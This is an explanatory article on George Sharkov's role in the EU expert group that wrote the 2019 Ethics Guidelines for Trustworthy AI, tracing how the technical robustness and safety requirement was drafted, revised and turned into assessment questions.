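# George Sharkov and the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (2019)

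## Who is George Sharkov, and what was the expert group he joined?

George Sharkov (Georgi in some sources) is a Bulgarian specialist in cybersecurity and software quality. From 2018 to 2021 he sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group), a panel of 52 advisers appointed in June 2018 by the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm. On 8 April 2019 the expert group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines), a voluntary code for organisations that develop or use AI systems. The Guidelines list seven requirements that such systems should meet. One of them, technical robustness and safety, includes resilience to attack, which is close to the work Sharkov has done for much of his career.

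The Guidelines are a collective text, and 52 people put their names to it. Whether anyone can credit the requirement to Sharkov depends on whom he represented in the group and how the group wrote the text.

### A career in software and security

Sharkov worked in AI before he moved into security. According to *George Sharkov* (2026), a profile by the Bulgarian news agency BTA, he graduated in mathematics from Sofia University in 1986, worked as a researcher at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences until 1993, and defended a doctorate in artificial intelligence that year. He later did postdoctoral training at Ghent University in Belgium and held academic posts at the University of Plovdiv. The Commission picked him twenty-five years after his doctorate, and most of his work in between was outside AI.

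From 1994, Sharkov managed international teams that wrote software for finance and electronic commerce, according to *George Sharkov*, a short biography by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, the business association he later represented. Since 2003 (2004 according to BTA) he has run the European Software Institute's Center Eastern Europe in Sofia, which has a laboratory for cyber resilience, and since 2016 he has also headed the Cybersecurity Lab at Sofia Tech Park. He trains and appraises organisations in software quality and in resilience, meaning the ability to keep working through an attack or a breakdown. His career as a practitioner making software dependable overlaps with the robustness requirement in the Guidelines, but the overlap doesn't show that he influenced the text.

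He also worked for the Bulgarian state, leading the development of its National Cyber Security Strategy, which the government adopted in 2016, and serving as national cybersecurity coordinator. Sources disagree about when he was coordinator. His biography at the Alliance dates the post to 2014–2017 and also lists him as adviser to the prime minister in 2017. According to BTA, he was coordinator and adviser to the defence minister from 2017 to 2019. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s Gyurov caretaker Cabinet* (2026) dates both posts to 2014–2021.

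The Alliance's dates for his time as coordinator look the most reliable. When it announced his appointment to the expert group in 2018, it referred to the coordinator's post in the past tense and said he was advising the defence minister on cyber defence, so he is unlikely to have still been coordinator in 2019. The longer date ranges probably combine his time in both jobs.

### The seat of a small-business association

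The European Commission invited applications to the expert group in March 2018 and gave candidates a month to apply. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for up to 30 members. Some would be appointed in a personal capacity, and these had to act independently and declare any conflicts of interest. Others would represent an interest shared by several organisations. Organisations could also be members themselves and send a representative. The Commission received nearly 500 applications and named 52 experts from academia, business and civil society on 14 June, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

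The blog post *europaeu ai* (2018) reproduces the list of members, where Sharkov appears as "Cyber Expert, European DIGITAL SME Alliance". The Alliance is an association of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in the digital sector, so Sharkov was a security expert who held a small-business lobby's seat in the group.

In *DIGITAL SME expert George Sharkov joins European Commission Expert Group*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wrote of "appointing its expert" and said that he would draw attention to the role of digital SMEs in European AI, which is a representative's job. It added that Sharkov looked forward to bridging the gap between research and practice in AI and cybersecurity, a general hope, though closer to his own field. The announcement did not assign him to write or lead work on the security of AI systems.

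The European DIGITAL SME Alliance returned to the subject once a draft of the Guidelines existed. Its article *DIGITAL SME joins the European AI Alliance to shape European AI debate* states that the association had contributed to the drafting through Sharkov, but does not name a passage or a topic. It says that companies that followed the Guidelines could sell their products under the label "Trustworthy AI made in Europe". The association's president, Oliver Grün, argued that European digital SMEs already offered more security, privacy and quality than others. The association was therefore promoting its members partly on security, the field in which Sharkov worked.

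### What the Commission asked for

The expert group had to write two documents. The first, the Guidelines, is for people who build, deploy or use AI systems. The second, the Policy and Investment Recommendations, is for the EU institutions and national governments. The group delivered it on 26 June 2019, and the European Commission counts 33 recommendations in it. Neither document committed the Commission to any follow-up.

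The Guidelines are voluntary because the Commission explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group has no power to make binding rules, as Smuha (2019) points out in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Nathalie Smuha is a lawyer who coordinated the group from inside the Commission, so she knows the process at first hand and has some stake in defending it. She notes that the group used its second document to call for work on binding rules. It wanted the EU to consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

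Members worked unpaid, with travel expenses covered. Under the rules of procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, anyone who missed two meetings in a row could be replaced by a candidate from a reserve list. The call for applications bound members to professional secrecy, but it also committed the Commission to publishing agendas, minutes and participants' submissions, except where disclosure would harm a protected interest. Those documents are the natural place to look for evidence of what a single member contributed.

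### Nine meetings and a consultation

The draft was originally due in the summer of 2018. That was never realistic, because the members were only in place from mid-June, and the group was given until the end of the year for a draft and three more months for a revised version. Smuha lists nine meetings between 28 June 2018 and 19 March 2019, five before the draft came out and four after. Four of the nine took two days, so the 52 members had thirteen days of meetings to agree on a code of ethics while also preparing a second report. She reports heavy criticism of the schedule, some of it from members. She also mentions many online exchanges between meetings. Much of the wording must have been worked out in those exchanges, so the minutes can give only a partial record.

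The expert group released the draft on 18 December 2018. Anyone could comment on it until 1 February 2019 through the European AI Alliance, an online forum the Commission had set up for public debate. Sharkov's association joined the forum but is a separate body. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) reports over 500 comments. Member state representatives gave their views at a meeting on 22 January.

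Some comments changed the structure of the text. The draft had given trustworthy AI two components. The first was respect for rights, regulation and ethical principles, and the second was technical robustness. Commenters objected that this blurred the line between legal requirements and ethical principles that go beyond them. The group set up a small legal task force, and the final version separates lawful AI from ethical AI and keeps robustness as its own component. Other commenters asked what to do when two principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Under that section, a system should not go ahead in its proposed form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

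Respondents to the consultation also objected to a phrase that the Alliance had welcomed. Smuha writes that they found the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow, because an ethical framework should cover every AI application in Europe, wherever its maker is based. A small-business association could presumably accept this wider scope, but it weakened the idea of the Guidelines as a trade mark for European-made AI.

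On other points the comments contradicted one another, and the members disagreed too. The worst dispute was over whether the Guidelines should list artificial general intelligence (machines able to learn any intellectual task that a human can) as a concern. The members argued about it until the last hour of the last meeting. According to Smuha, the camps in the most controversial debates often did not match the interest groups at all. A member's organisation is therefore an unreliable guide to that member's position.

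### Consensus, and what a signature meant

The expert group had to adopt its documents by consensus, or by simple majority vote if consensus failed. Members who lost a vote could attach their reasons to the document. Any member could also withhold their signature and write a dissenting opinion, but all the members, including Sharkov, signed the Guidelines.

The first page of the Guidelines states that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in the document, which Smuha takes to mean that the consensus covered the text as a whole. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) similarly stated that it left open members' individual positions "on specific points". Sharkov's signature therefore shows that he could accept the Guidelines, but not that he wrote, proposed or even liked any given sentence, and the same is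 true of the other 51 members.

### The frame of the Guidelines

The text they signed defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust, since even a well-meant system can do harm by accident. The first chapter draws four ethical principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision). The second chapter uses these principles to derive the seven requirements. Human agency and oversight comes first, followed by technical robustness and safety. The other five cover privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fair treatment of a diverse public, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. The third chapter contains the assessment list, which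 turns each requirement into questions an organisation can ask about its own system.

The members trusted the assessment list less than any other part of the guidelines. They had planned to test it on a few real applications before releasing it, but they ran out of time. At their suggestion, the Commission instead ran a pilot from 26 June to 1 December 2019, in which organisations tested the questions and reported back. The revised list, known as ALTAI, appeared in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Sharkov was still a member of the expert group then, according to BTA's dates.

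### Minister for eleven weeks

In 2026 Sharkov returned to government, this time as minister of electronic governance in Andrey Gyurov's caretaker cabinet, which took office on 19 February to run Bulgaria until an election. His priority was that election. BTA's *George Sharkov Assumes Office as Caretaker Minister of Electronic Governance* (2026) describes work on certifying the voting machines and improving video surveillance of polling stations, with a role for civil society groups and independent experts in the certification. BTA's *Electronic Governance Minister* (2026) reports that in late April he told an event on disinformation that institutions had to react to attacks in real time, not just work out months later how they had happened.

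He is no longer in office. Rumen Radev's coalition won an outright majority on 19 April, and parliament elected the new government on 8 May, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s Radev Cabinet* (2026). Sharkov handed over to Ivan Vasilev the same day, according to BTA's *Caretaker Cabinet Hands Over Executive Power to New Regular Government* (2026). Sharkov's ministry no longer exists under the new government. The Sofia Globe reports that it moved to the economy ministry, but Vasilev described a merger with the innovation ministry, and his new department is called the Ministry of Innovation and Digital Transformation.

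## What does the requirement of technical robustness and safety ask for, and how did it change?

The expert group linked technical robustness and safety closely to the principle of preventing harm. Under the final version, which the European Commission published, developers should plan for risks so that a system reliably behaves as intended, does as little accidental harm as possible and does no unacceptable harm. This should hold even if the system's surroundings change or other agents, "human and artificial", work against it. The rest of the requirement has four parts.

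### Resilience to attack and security

AI systems, like all software, have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. The expert group named three targets: the data, the model, and the hardware and software that the system runs on. In data poisoning, attackers tamper with what a system learns from in order to change its behaviour. Model leakage exposes a trained model, or information held in it, to people who should not have it. A successful attack can change the system's decisions or shut it down.

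Developers should also consider what others might do with a system that works properly. They should take steps to prevent or limit both dual use (such as using a civilian system for military purposes) and deliberate abuse.

The expert group did not specify how skilled an attacker a system should withstand. In a separate section on methods, it suggested having testers try to break the system and rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but it set no pass mark. Setting one would have been hard in 2019. Kuwajima and Ishikawa noted in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) that engineers had no established protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier misclassify them with high confidence.

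### Fallback plan and general safety

A fallback plan sets out what a system should do when something goes wrong. The Guidelines suggest, for example, that the system can switch from statistical methods to fixed rules or ask a human operator before it continues. Without such a plan, a system may carry on in a situation it cannot handle.

Under the broader requirement of general safety, a system should do its job without harming living beings or the environment, and the organisation behind it should have a process for assessing risks. The protection a system needs depends on the size of the risk, which depends on what the system can do. If developers can foresee a particularly high risk, they should build and test safety measures in advance.

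The text does not define a high risk or set a rule for when the fallback should start. It also sets no response time for the human operator, although a handover only helps if the operator is there and has time to act.

### Accuracy

The Guidelines define accuracy as a system's ability to make correct judgements, such as classifying information correctly or making correct predictions. Accuracy matters most where a system directly affects human lives. When errors are unavoidable, the system should be able to indicate how likely they are, so that people know when to check.

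The requirement sets no minimum level of accuracy and recommends no particular way of measuring it. The choice of measure matters because a system can miss something that is there or report something that isn't, and a single percentage hides the balance between these errors. An overall score can also hide poor results in particular conditions, such as rain, so Kuwajima and Ishikawa objected to the habit of scoring a system on a whole data set at once. For a pedestrian detector, they would split the test data by type of pedestrian and by weather, with help from people who know the field.

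### Reliability and reproducibility

A reliable system works properly across a range of inputs and situations. A reproducible one behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. A system can be reproducible but unreliable, like a detector that makes the same mistake every time there is fog.

Reliability guards against systems that do well in the laboratory but fail in the field. Reproducibility lets people check claims about a system, since an engineer who gets a different result from every run cannot easily tell whether a repair has worked. The expert group again left the developer to decide what range of situations to test, how many times to repeat the tests and how much variation to tolerate.

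### An invented example: faults on a gas pipeline

Suppose a fault detector on a gas pipeline reads 10,000 measurements a day. Ten of them come from faults, and the detector is right 99% of the time on faults and normal readings alike. On an average day it catches 9.9 of the 10 faults, so it misses about one every ten days. It also misjudges 1% of the 9,990 normal readings, which causes about 100 false alarms. The operators get roughly 110 alarms a day, and only about one in eleven is real.

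A detector that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would be right on 9,990 of the 10,000 readings. That is an accuracy of 99.9%, higher than the working detector's. For even half of its alarms to be real, the working detector would have to cut its error rate on normal readings from 1% to about 0.1%. Until then, it helps to tell the operators how likely errors are. If they know that ten alarms in eleven are false, they can set up a quick second check. Otherwise, they might learn to ignore the alarm.

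If an attacker poisoned the training data so that the detector treated every real fault as normal, it would still be right on about 9,890 readings, and its accuracy would fall only from 99% to 98.9%. Someone watching that figure would probably not notice the change, so the operators need to protect the data itself.

If a sensor breaks or the readings look nothing like the training data, the fallback plan could have the detector hand over to a fixed pressure limit or call an operator. Reliability matters because the 99% may come from tests done in summer. If the error rate on normal readings rose to 3% in winter, the operators would face about 300 false alarms a day. If the detector is reproducible, engineers who adjust it can run the old and new versions on the same recorded readings and know that any difference comes from the adjustment.

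Developers of real systems face the same trade-off. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) worked with SMIRK, a research prototype that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians, and judged false alarms to be the main hazard. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but sudden braking for nothing might cause a rear-end collision. On a pipeline, missed leaks may well be the greater hazard, because they could go unnoticed for days. I think the best defence of a text without numbers is that no single accuracy threshold would suit both systems.

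### From the draft to the final version

The draft that the European Commission published for comment had ten requirements, listed alphabetically to stress that they were equally important. Robustness was eighth and safety ninth. The final version has seven, because the expert group merged four pairs, including robustness and safety, and added societal and environmental well-being. The wording of the robustness and safety requirement also changed.

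| Subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Hacking in general; data tampering and unauthorised access as products of poor governance | Data, model and infrastructure as separate targets |
| Misuse | Only in the questions on safety | Dual use and abuse by malicious actors |
| Other agents | No mention | Adversarial behaviour by people or other AI systems |
| Safety measures | Processes for assessing risks | Also measures scaled to the risk, and so to the system's capabilities |
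| Errors | A sound development process | Also an indication of how likely errors are |
| Reproducibility | Results that an independent evaluation can confirm | Same behaviour under the same conditions |

Most of the additions concern security, and security specialists may have prompted some of them. The final version also has a footnote on bringing the AI and security communities together.

But the draft already contained much of this in other places. Its passage on data governance warned that malicious data could change a system's behaviour, especially if the system keeps learning. Its section on methods called for systems that can cope with adversarial data, and described how small changes to an image could lead a system to confuse a school bus with an ostrich. The chapter on ethical purpose discussed dual use. The draft also scaled safety measures, calling for more testing of systems with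 more autonomy. The final version ties protection to capabilities instead, which also covers a powerful system under close human supervision. The expert group thus largely gathered scattered points under this requirement. The clearest novelty is the reference to other artificial agents as possible adversaries.

In the draft, trustworthiness required that an independent evaluation could confirm and reproduce the accuracy of a system's results. The final requirement also drops this condition, although auditing appears under accountability. A developer could therefore meet the wording on reproducibility with in-house tests alone. The definition of reproducibility became clearer, however. The draft had described it as consistency across different situations and input data, which is closer to what the final version calls reliability.

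### How the assessment list turns the requirement into questions

The 2019 assessment list has 131 questions across all seven requirements, and those on technical robustness and safety follow that requirement's four parts. Under security, an organisation has to consider "potential forms of attacks to which the AI system could be vulnerable". If its system could have a dual use, it also has to consider preventive measures, which may include not releasing the system. Under safety, it has to consider whether it has defined the thresholds that trigger a fallback plan. Under accuracy, it has to consider what "level and definition of accuracy" the particular use requires. The requirement itself sets no thresholds, so the list leaves each organisation to set its own.

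Many of the questions in the draft were open, such as "What are the forms of attack to which the AI system is vulnerable?" The matching question in the final version starts with "Did you assess", so an organisation can answer yes instead of having to name the attacks. This makes it easier to treat the questions as a box-ticking exercise, although the expert group had warned in the draft that trustworthy AI was not about ticking boxes.

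The draft also announced specific metrics, with questions and actions for each, and versions of the list for four uses of AI: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The final list has no such versions and no metrics for robustness.

According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2019), the expert group set out roles in using the list for everyone from the board and the legal department to procurement staff and developers. It also advised organisations to pay close attention to questions they could not easily answer. That advice is sensible, because an organisation learns something useful when it finds it cannot say how accurate its system needs to be.

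### What the pilot and ALTAI changed

In the 2019 pilot, organisations could respond through an online survey, in-depth interviews or the European AI Alliance. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020). The expert group's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, says that the list revised in response, ALTAI, is shorter, has simpler questions and less overlap, and separates legal duties from recommendations. The website describes these changes for the list as a whole, so it is unclear whether pilot participants asked for any particular question on robustness.

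In ALTAI this requirement has 21 numbered questions, some with follow-ups. It still has four parts, but the fallback plan has moved from the part on safety to the part on reliability. Several questions are more concrete than before. The study by Borg and colleagues shows that they now cover cybersecurity certification, security updates and systems that keep learning while in use. The questions Inside Global Tech lists include whether the organisation has defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use, and whether it can tell when a change to the system merits a new review.

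Another question is whether there is a proper procedure for "results with a low confidence score". The 2019 list had no such question, although the guidelines included a duty to indicate how likely errors are. The pipeline company in the example would have to decide in advance what to do when the detector gives a reading only a 60% chance of being a fault.

Borg and colleagues tested ALTAI on SMIRK, using a fictional supplier of car parts. They found every question on technical robustness and safety relevant but very broad, and the developer has to argue that its own measures are sufficient. For SMIRK, they could answer many questions by pointing to existing car-industry standards, and they concluded that proper safety and security certification would be enough to satisfy ALTAI. They wanted ALTAI to refer to such standards explicitly. The study is only an illustration, as the researchers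 assessed a prototype they had inside knowledge of. Still, it suggests that ALTAI adds little for firms in heavily regulated industries, while firms without comparable standards have only the broad questions to guide them.

They also found that the overlap remained, since the questions on risk management under accountability largely repeated those on general safety. They thought this requirement covered too much and proposed splitting it into "Accuracy and Robustness" and "Safety and Security". *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework built around ALTAI, similarly separates robustness and reliability from human safety. The expert group had merged robustness and safety in 2019, but people who work with the list seem to find it easier to treat them separately.

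*E-LENS* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that most of ALTAI's questions need only a yes or no, and that the list lacks recommendations a developer could act on. That seems fair for accuracy in particular, since a developer can answer every question and still not know whether 99% is good enough. The AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, has not settled the matter either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist for Article 15 of the Act, but providers who use it still have to state their own accuracy threshold and explain how they chose it.

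## How much of the requirement can be traced to Sharkov or to other security experts?

Sharkov's name appears only once, in the attendance list for the first meeting, in the minutes, slides, agendas and workshop report that the European Commission issued during the drafting in 2018. These papers therefore show only that he was there. The evidence is somewhat better for two outside advisers from Cambridge, because a footnote in the final guidelines cites a report that both helped to write.

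### What the drafting papers record

According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), 44 of the 52 members, including Sharkov, met in Brussels on 27 June 2018. They split into four groups to rank themes for the Guidelines. The note-taker summarised the discussion without naming the speakers. Members raised concerns about military uses of AI and wanted people to keep control over it, but the summary of the ethics session contains nothing about attacks on AI systems. Commission officials told the members that whatever they produced "must be a collective work".

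The members addressed the subject more directly at a workshop that September. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) (AI HLEG is the expert group's abbreviation) contains early forms of several ideas in the requirement. Participants wanted developers to tell users how robust a system is to attack, and wanted systems to fail gracefully. They also asked for measures of confidence as well as accuracy, which is close to the final version's duty to indicate how likely errors are.

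Nobody can tell from the report whose ideas these were. The speakers may not have been members, since observers, invited experts and candidates from the reserve list also took part. Volunteers moderated the sessions and took notes, but the slides for the day, the European Commission's *First Workshop* (2018), have question marks in place of their names. The word "trustworthy" has no known author either. Some participants preferred it to "trusted", the term then in use, and by December it was in the draft's title.

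Subgroups wrote the first drafts. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), a set of slides for an October meeting in Helsinki, divides the Guidelines among four of them: core values, implementation, a checklist based on use cases, and red lines (uses of AI to rule out altogether). Eight more subgroups worked on the Policy and Investment Recommendations. Two rapporteurs in each subgroup led the drafting and kept the latest version on the Commission's document platform. They had to send their first sections by 21 October to Smuha, the coordinator, who would then circulate a master version for comments. Two more rounds followed, with deadlines on 16 November and 3 December. The slides also list a help line for fact-finding from McKinsey, Accenture and others, so some of the material may have come from consultants.

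Robustness and safety probably fell to the subgroup on implementation. The Commission's plan divided trusted AI into ethical intent and proper implementation, with robustness under implementation. The draft also has both requirements in its chapter on realising trustworthy AI. But no slide explicitly assigns them to a subgroup. The rapporteurs for implementation were "Virginia & Jean-François", and the only members with those first names were the AI researcher Virginia Dignum and the entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné. Sharkov was not among the 21 people who filled the 24 rapporteur positions across all twelve subgroups.

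Sharkov may well have written something even so. In its slides for 8 November, the European Commission told every member to join the core writing teams of two subgroups and asked for more written contributions, but it did not list who had joined which. Implementation was the obvious choice for Sharkov as a security specialist, but as the representative of a small-business association he also had good reason to choose the subgroup on business impact. The two subgroups were scheduled to meet at the same time that day, in different rooms.

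The Commission's public register of expert groups does not help either, because the entry copied in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists no subgroups, so the teams that drafted the text were informal. Sharkov's association's claim that it contributed to the drafting through him is therefore plausible, but the published papers do not show what it contributed. Successive versions of the subgroup's text might show this, if the Commission kept them.

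### Bonnet, Tallinn and the advisers from Cambridge

Another member, Yann Bonnet of ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, had a professional interest in security. He and Sharkov both attended the first meeting, and neither was a rapporteur. Both could be expected to press for stronger wording on attacks, and nothing in the drafting papers suggests that one was more likely than the other to have done so.

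Jaan Tallinn is a different case because he had links to people who gave written advice. He co-founded the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies the security implications of new technologies. Two of its researchers, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, responded to the public consultation on the draft.

Avin and Belfield argued in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* that robustness and safety were particularly important requirements. They wrote that nobody would call a bridge trustworthy if it was unreliable, could not withstand an attack or endangered its users. They proposed additional methods, mostly from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report they had co-written on how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might use AI over the following five years.

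The proposals under the heading "Learning from and with the Cybersecurity Community" included red teaming, in which security experts attack an organisation's own systems to find weak points, and confidential channels for reporting flaws. They also included mathematical proofs that a system will work as intended, and tools that detect attempts to copy a model from outside.

A footnote in the final version cites the same report and calls for convergence between the AI and security communities. The AI HLEG's draft had no such footnote in its requirements on robustness and safety. A neighbouring footnote in the final version refers to section 2.7 of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, which Avin and Belfield had quoted in their response. That section and the final requirement both cover the malicious use of AI and its protection from attack.

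The footnote shows that the expert group knew the report and thought it worth recommending, but not how the report reached the group. The timing and the two shared references suggest that it came through the response from Cambridge, and this is the strongest link between any security expert and the text. But Tallinn could have recommended the report himself, and other members could have read it, since it had received coverage across Europe. The Coordinated Plan was an official EU document, so members could easily have found it without Cambridge. When Sharkov was appointed, his association wrote that he hoped to bridge research and practice in AI and cybersecurity. The call for convergence resembles that aim, so he may have wanted the footnote too.

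The group did not follow the Cambridge advice closely in other respects. Avin and Belfield thought robustness and safety worked best as stand-alone requirements, but the group merged them. The requirement also leaves out their proposals for secure hardware and for assessing the risks of research before publishing it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described its role modestly when the Guidelines came out, saying that Tallinn had been one of the 52 experts and that Belfield and Avin had "contributed advice".

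### What other security specialists asked for

Other security experts also responded to the consultation, and some of their requests match the final version too. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, asked for the most. Its *Comments on the “Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI”* (2019) urged the expert group to add security as a separate requirement or replace robustness with it. CISPA considered robustness a part of IT security, not the other way round. It said the draft did not address confidentiality, misuse by insiders, or tampering with the learning process.

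The group did some of this. The final version names data poisoning and model leakage, which is a breach of confidentiality. The group also added "and security" to the heading "Resilience to attack". But security is still only one part of robustness, and the requirement does not mention insiders.

CISPA also wanted developers to start by defining who might attack the system and what that person could do, instead of going through particular attacks. This matters because a defence that stops an outsider with a laptop may be useless against an employee with access to the training data. The expert group kept to its own approach and still asked about potential forms of attack in the 2019 assessment list.

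Eurosmart, an association of the digital security industry, complained that the draft dealt mainly with safety and that this was not enough to protect AI systems. Its *On the Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* called for penetration tests, in which people try to break into a system, and for third-party certification under the EU's cybersecurity framework. The final version suggests having testers try to break a system, but the draft had already mentioned adversarial tests and rewards for finding flaws. The requirement does not include certification, and a question about it was added only with ALTAI.

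A match between one of the more than 500 consultation comments and the final text proves little, since several people may have asked for the same thing. Smuha mentions a summary of the comments and the group's response, published with the Guidelines. Such a summary could link a change to the consultation, but not to the member who argued for it inside the group.

The comments are more useful as evidence about the draft. CISPA advised the expert group to consult IT-security experts, although the group already included Sharkov and Bonnet. So the draft did not read to outside specialists like the work of security experts. If Sharkov had pushed for stronger security language before December 2018, little of it had reached the requirement. Any influence he had on the requirement most likely came afterwards, when outside specialists were asking for the same thing and the group still had four meetings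 left. No document shows that he took part in discussions of the requirement during that period.

### How Sharkov read the text he had signed

Sharkov left a clearer record as a speaker. In slides from 2019 and 2020, he described the quality of AI as a sum of knowledge, technology, software, hardware and security. He thus treated security as part of quality from the start rather than something to add at the end, which fits his work appraising how organisations build software. The sum should not be taken literally, because good hardware does not make up for poor security when an attacker needs only one way in.

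He also likened AI safety to the supervision of industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, waterworks and pipelines. Operators typically watch such a process from a control room, and separate safety equipment can shut it down when a reading passes a fixed limit. The fallback plan in the Guidelines works in much the same way, by switching to fixed rules or to a human operator. The comparison works well for the pipeline detector described earlier, but it is less helpful for a system that ranks job applicants, because nobody can define a fair ranking with a figure set in advance, as engineers do for safe pressure.

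Sharkov went on to ask whether human oversight is always possible, although human agency and oversight is the first of the seven requirements he had signed. An operator on a pipeline may have minutes to check an alarm, but a program that blocks attacks on a computer network may have to act within a fraction of a second. In that case, a person can only set the program's limits beforehand and review its decisions later, and some of the systems that most need a fallback cannot ask a human before continuing.

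By 2023 Sharkov was commenting on the wording of the robustness requirement. He explained reproducibility as reproducing a system's behaviour, not its output. A chatbot, for example, may phrase its answer differently each time and still behave in the same way if it always refuses the same dangerous request. Developers still have the hard task of deciding which differences in output are harmless and which amount to different behaviour. His reading fits the final version, which refers to behaviour, better than the draft, which referred to results. This doesn't show that he helped write the requirement, because any careful reader of the final version could have made the same point four years later.

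In the same year Sharkov equated technically robust AI with standardisation. Standards could help by supplying the thresholds that the requirement lacks, and Borg and colleagues also wanted ALTAI to refer to them. But robustness is a property of a system, while a standard is an agreed way of building or checking one, so a system can pass every test in a standard and still fail against an attack that nobody had thought of when the standard was written.

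Sharkov has also taken part in standard-setting, in the group on securing AI at ETSI, a European standards organisation. The group's subject is close to the first part of the requirement, resilience to attack and security. His work there confirms that he knows the subject, but it is not evidence that he wrote that part of the Guidelines.

### Regulation, and who pays for it

Sharkov set out his position at greater length in a 2021 article with Todorova and Varbanov, which argued that guidelines are not enough without governance and certification. This was a frank admission from a member of the group that wrote the Guidelines, but it did not put him at odds with the group, which had itself recommended that the EU consider binding rules. Some participants in the 2018 workshop had also discussed a seal for trusted AI.

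The three also rightly called "error-free" data an unrealistic demand. People make mistakes when they label data by hand, sensors drift, and records go out of date. In the pipeline example, someone has to decide which past readings came from real faults, and some of those decisions will be wrong. A workable rule would require checking how many errors the data contain, whether they fall mostly on one kind of case, and how much they affect the result. The 2018 workshop report also says that no data set is perfect, but again doesn't attribute the point to anyone. Most engineers would agree with it, so the match is weak evidence of who made it.

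Their third complaint was that small firms are under-represented in standard-setting. A large company can pay someone to sit on a committee for years, while a firm with ten employees would lose a tenth of its staff by doing the same. If large companies write the standard, it may fit their products and paperwork. This argument could still be right even though Sharkov's association had an interest in it.

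The article's position on regulation as a whole is harder to follow. Sharkov and his co-authors wrote that Europe needs regulation more than innovation, but they also warned that compliance costs would overburden small firms. If that warning is right, it is strange for a defender of small firms to put regulation ahead of innovation.

An invented example shows when the two can be reconciled. Suppose certifying an AI product costs €40,000. That is 0.008% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in €500 million, but 4% for a firm that takes in €1 million, which could be most of its profit. Now suppose that without a common certificate, each large customer insists on its own audit and charges the supplier €15,000 for it. A certificate that all these customers accept would then save money for any firm with at least three of them. A firm with five would pay €40,000 instead of €75,000, while a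 firm with only one would pay €40,000 instead of €15,000.

Regulation can help some small firms if one certificate actually replaces the separate audits. It hurts firms that are just starting out and have few customers, which are often the ones trying something new. Giving small firms more seats on standards committees might make the rules simpler, but it would not remove the fixed cost of an assessment. Reducing that cost would require lighter requirements for low-risk products, or someone else to pay part of the bill. Without either change, the article's warning about costs weighs against its own preference for regulation over innovation.

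## How were the Guidelines and the make-up of the group criticised, and were the critics right?

The Guidelines were well received at first, even by people who later attacked them. According to Smuha, the Commission welcomed the expert group's work and supported its ethical framework in a communication on AI adopted the same day. The consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC and the digital-rights organisation Access Now had members in the group. In BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019), the three supported the text but wanted mandatory rules to come next.

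Reviewers mostly liked the practical side. The think tank cep, in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, called the text a useful first step and thought the assessment list would help organisations apply it, but wanted more concrete examples. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* was one of the most critical accounts of the drafting, yet it found the result far more concrete than the buzzwords in earlier voluntary codes. For instance, the expert group had told developers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before building it. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* argued that lawmakers could later turn the group's principles into law more easily because they were based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

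The best-known critic was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, who published an article on "ethics washing" in April 2019. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the Guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

### Did business dominate the group?

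Metzinger (2019) began his complaint about the group's make-up, in slides he presented on 19 March 2019, by counting 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. He added that only four members were philosophers. Sorting the Guidelines' own list of members by affiliation gives similar numbers, though they could shift by one or two because a few people fit more than one category.

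| Affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies, investors and consultants | 19 |
| Business associations | 5 |
| Universities and research institutes | 18 |
| Consumer, civil-society and trade-union groups | 7 |
| Public bodies and government advisers | 3 |

Of the five business associations, only Sharkov's specifically represents small firms. Two of the others represent the technology industry, one represents German industry and one represents banks. France's ANSSI is the only security agency on the list. Sharkov counts towards the business total because of his association, although the Commission's own list described him as a cyber expert.

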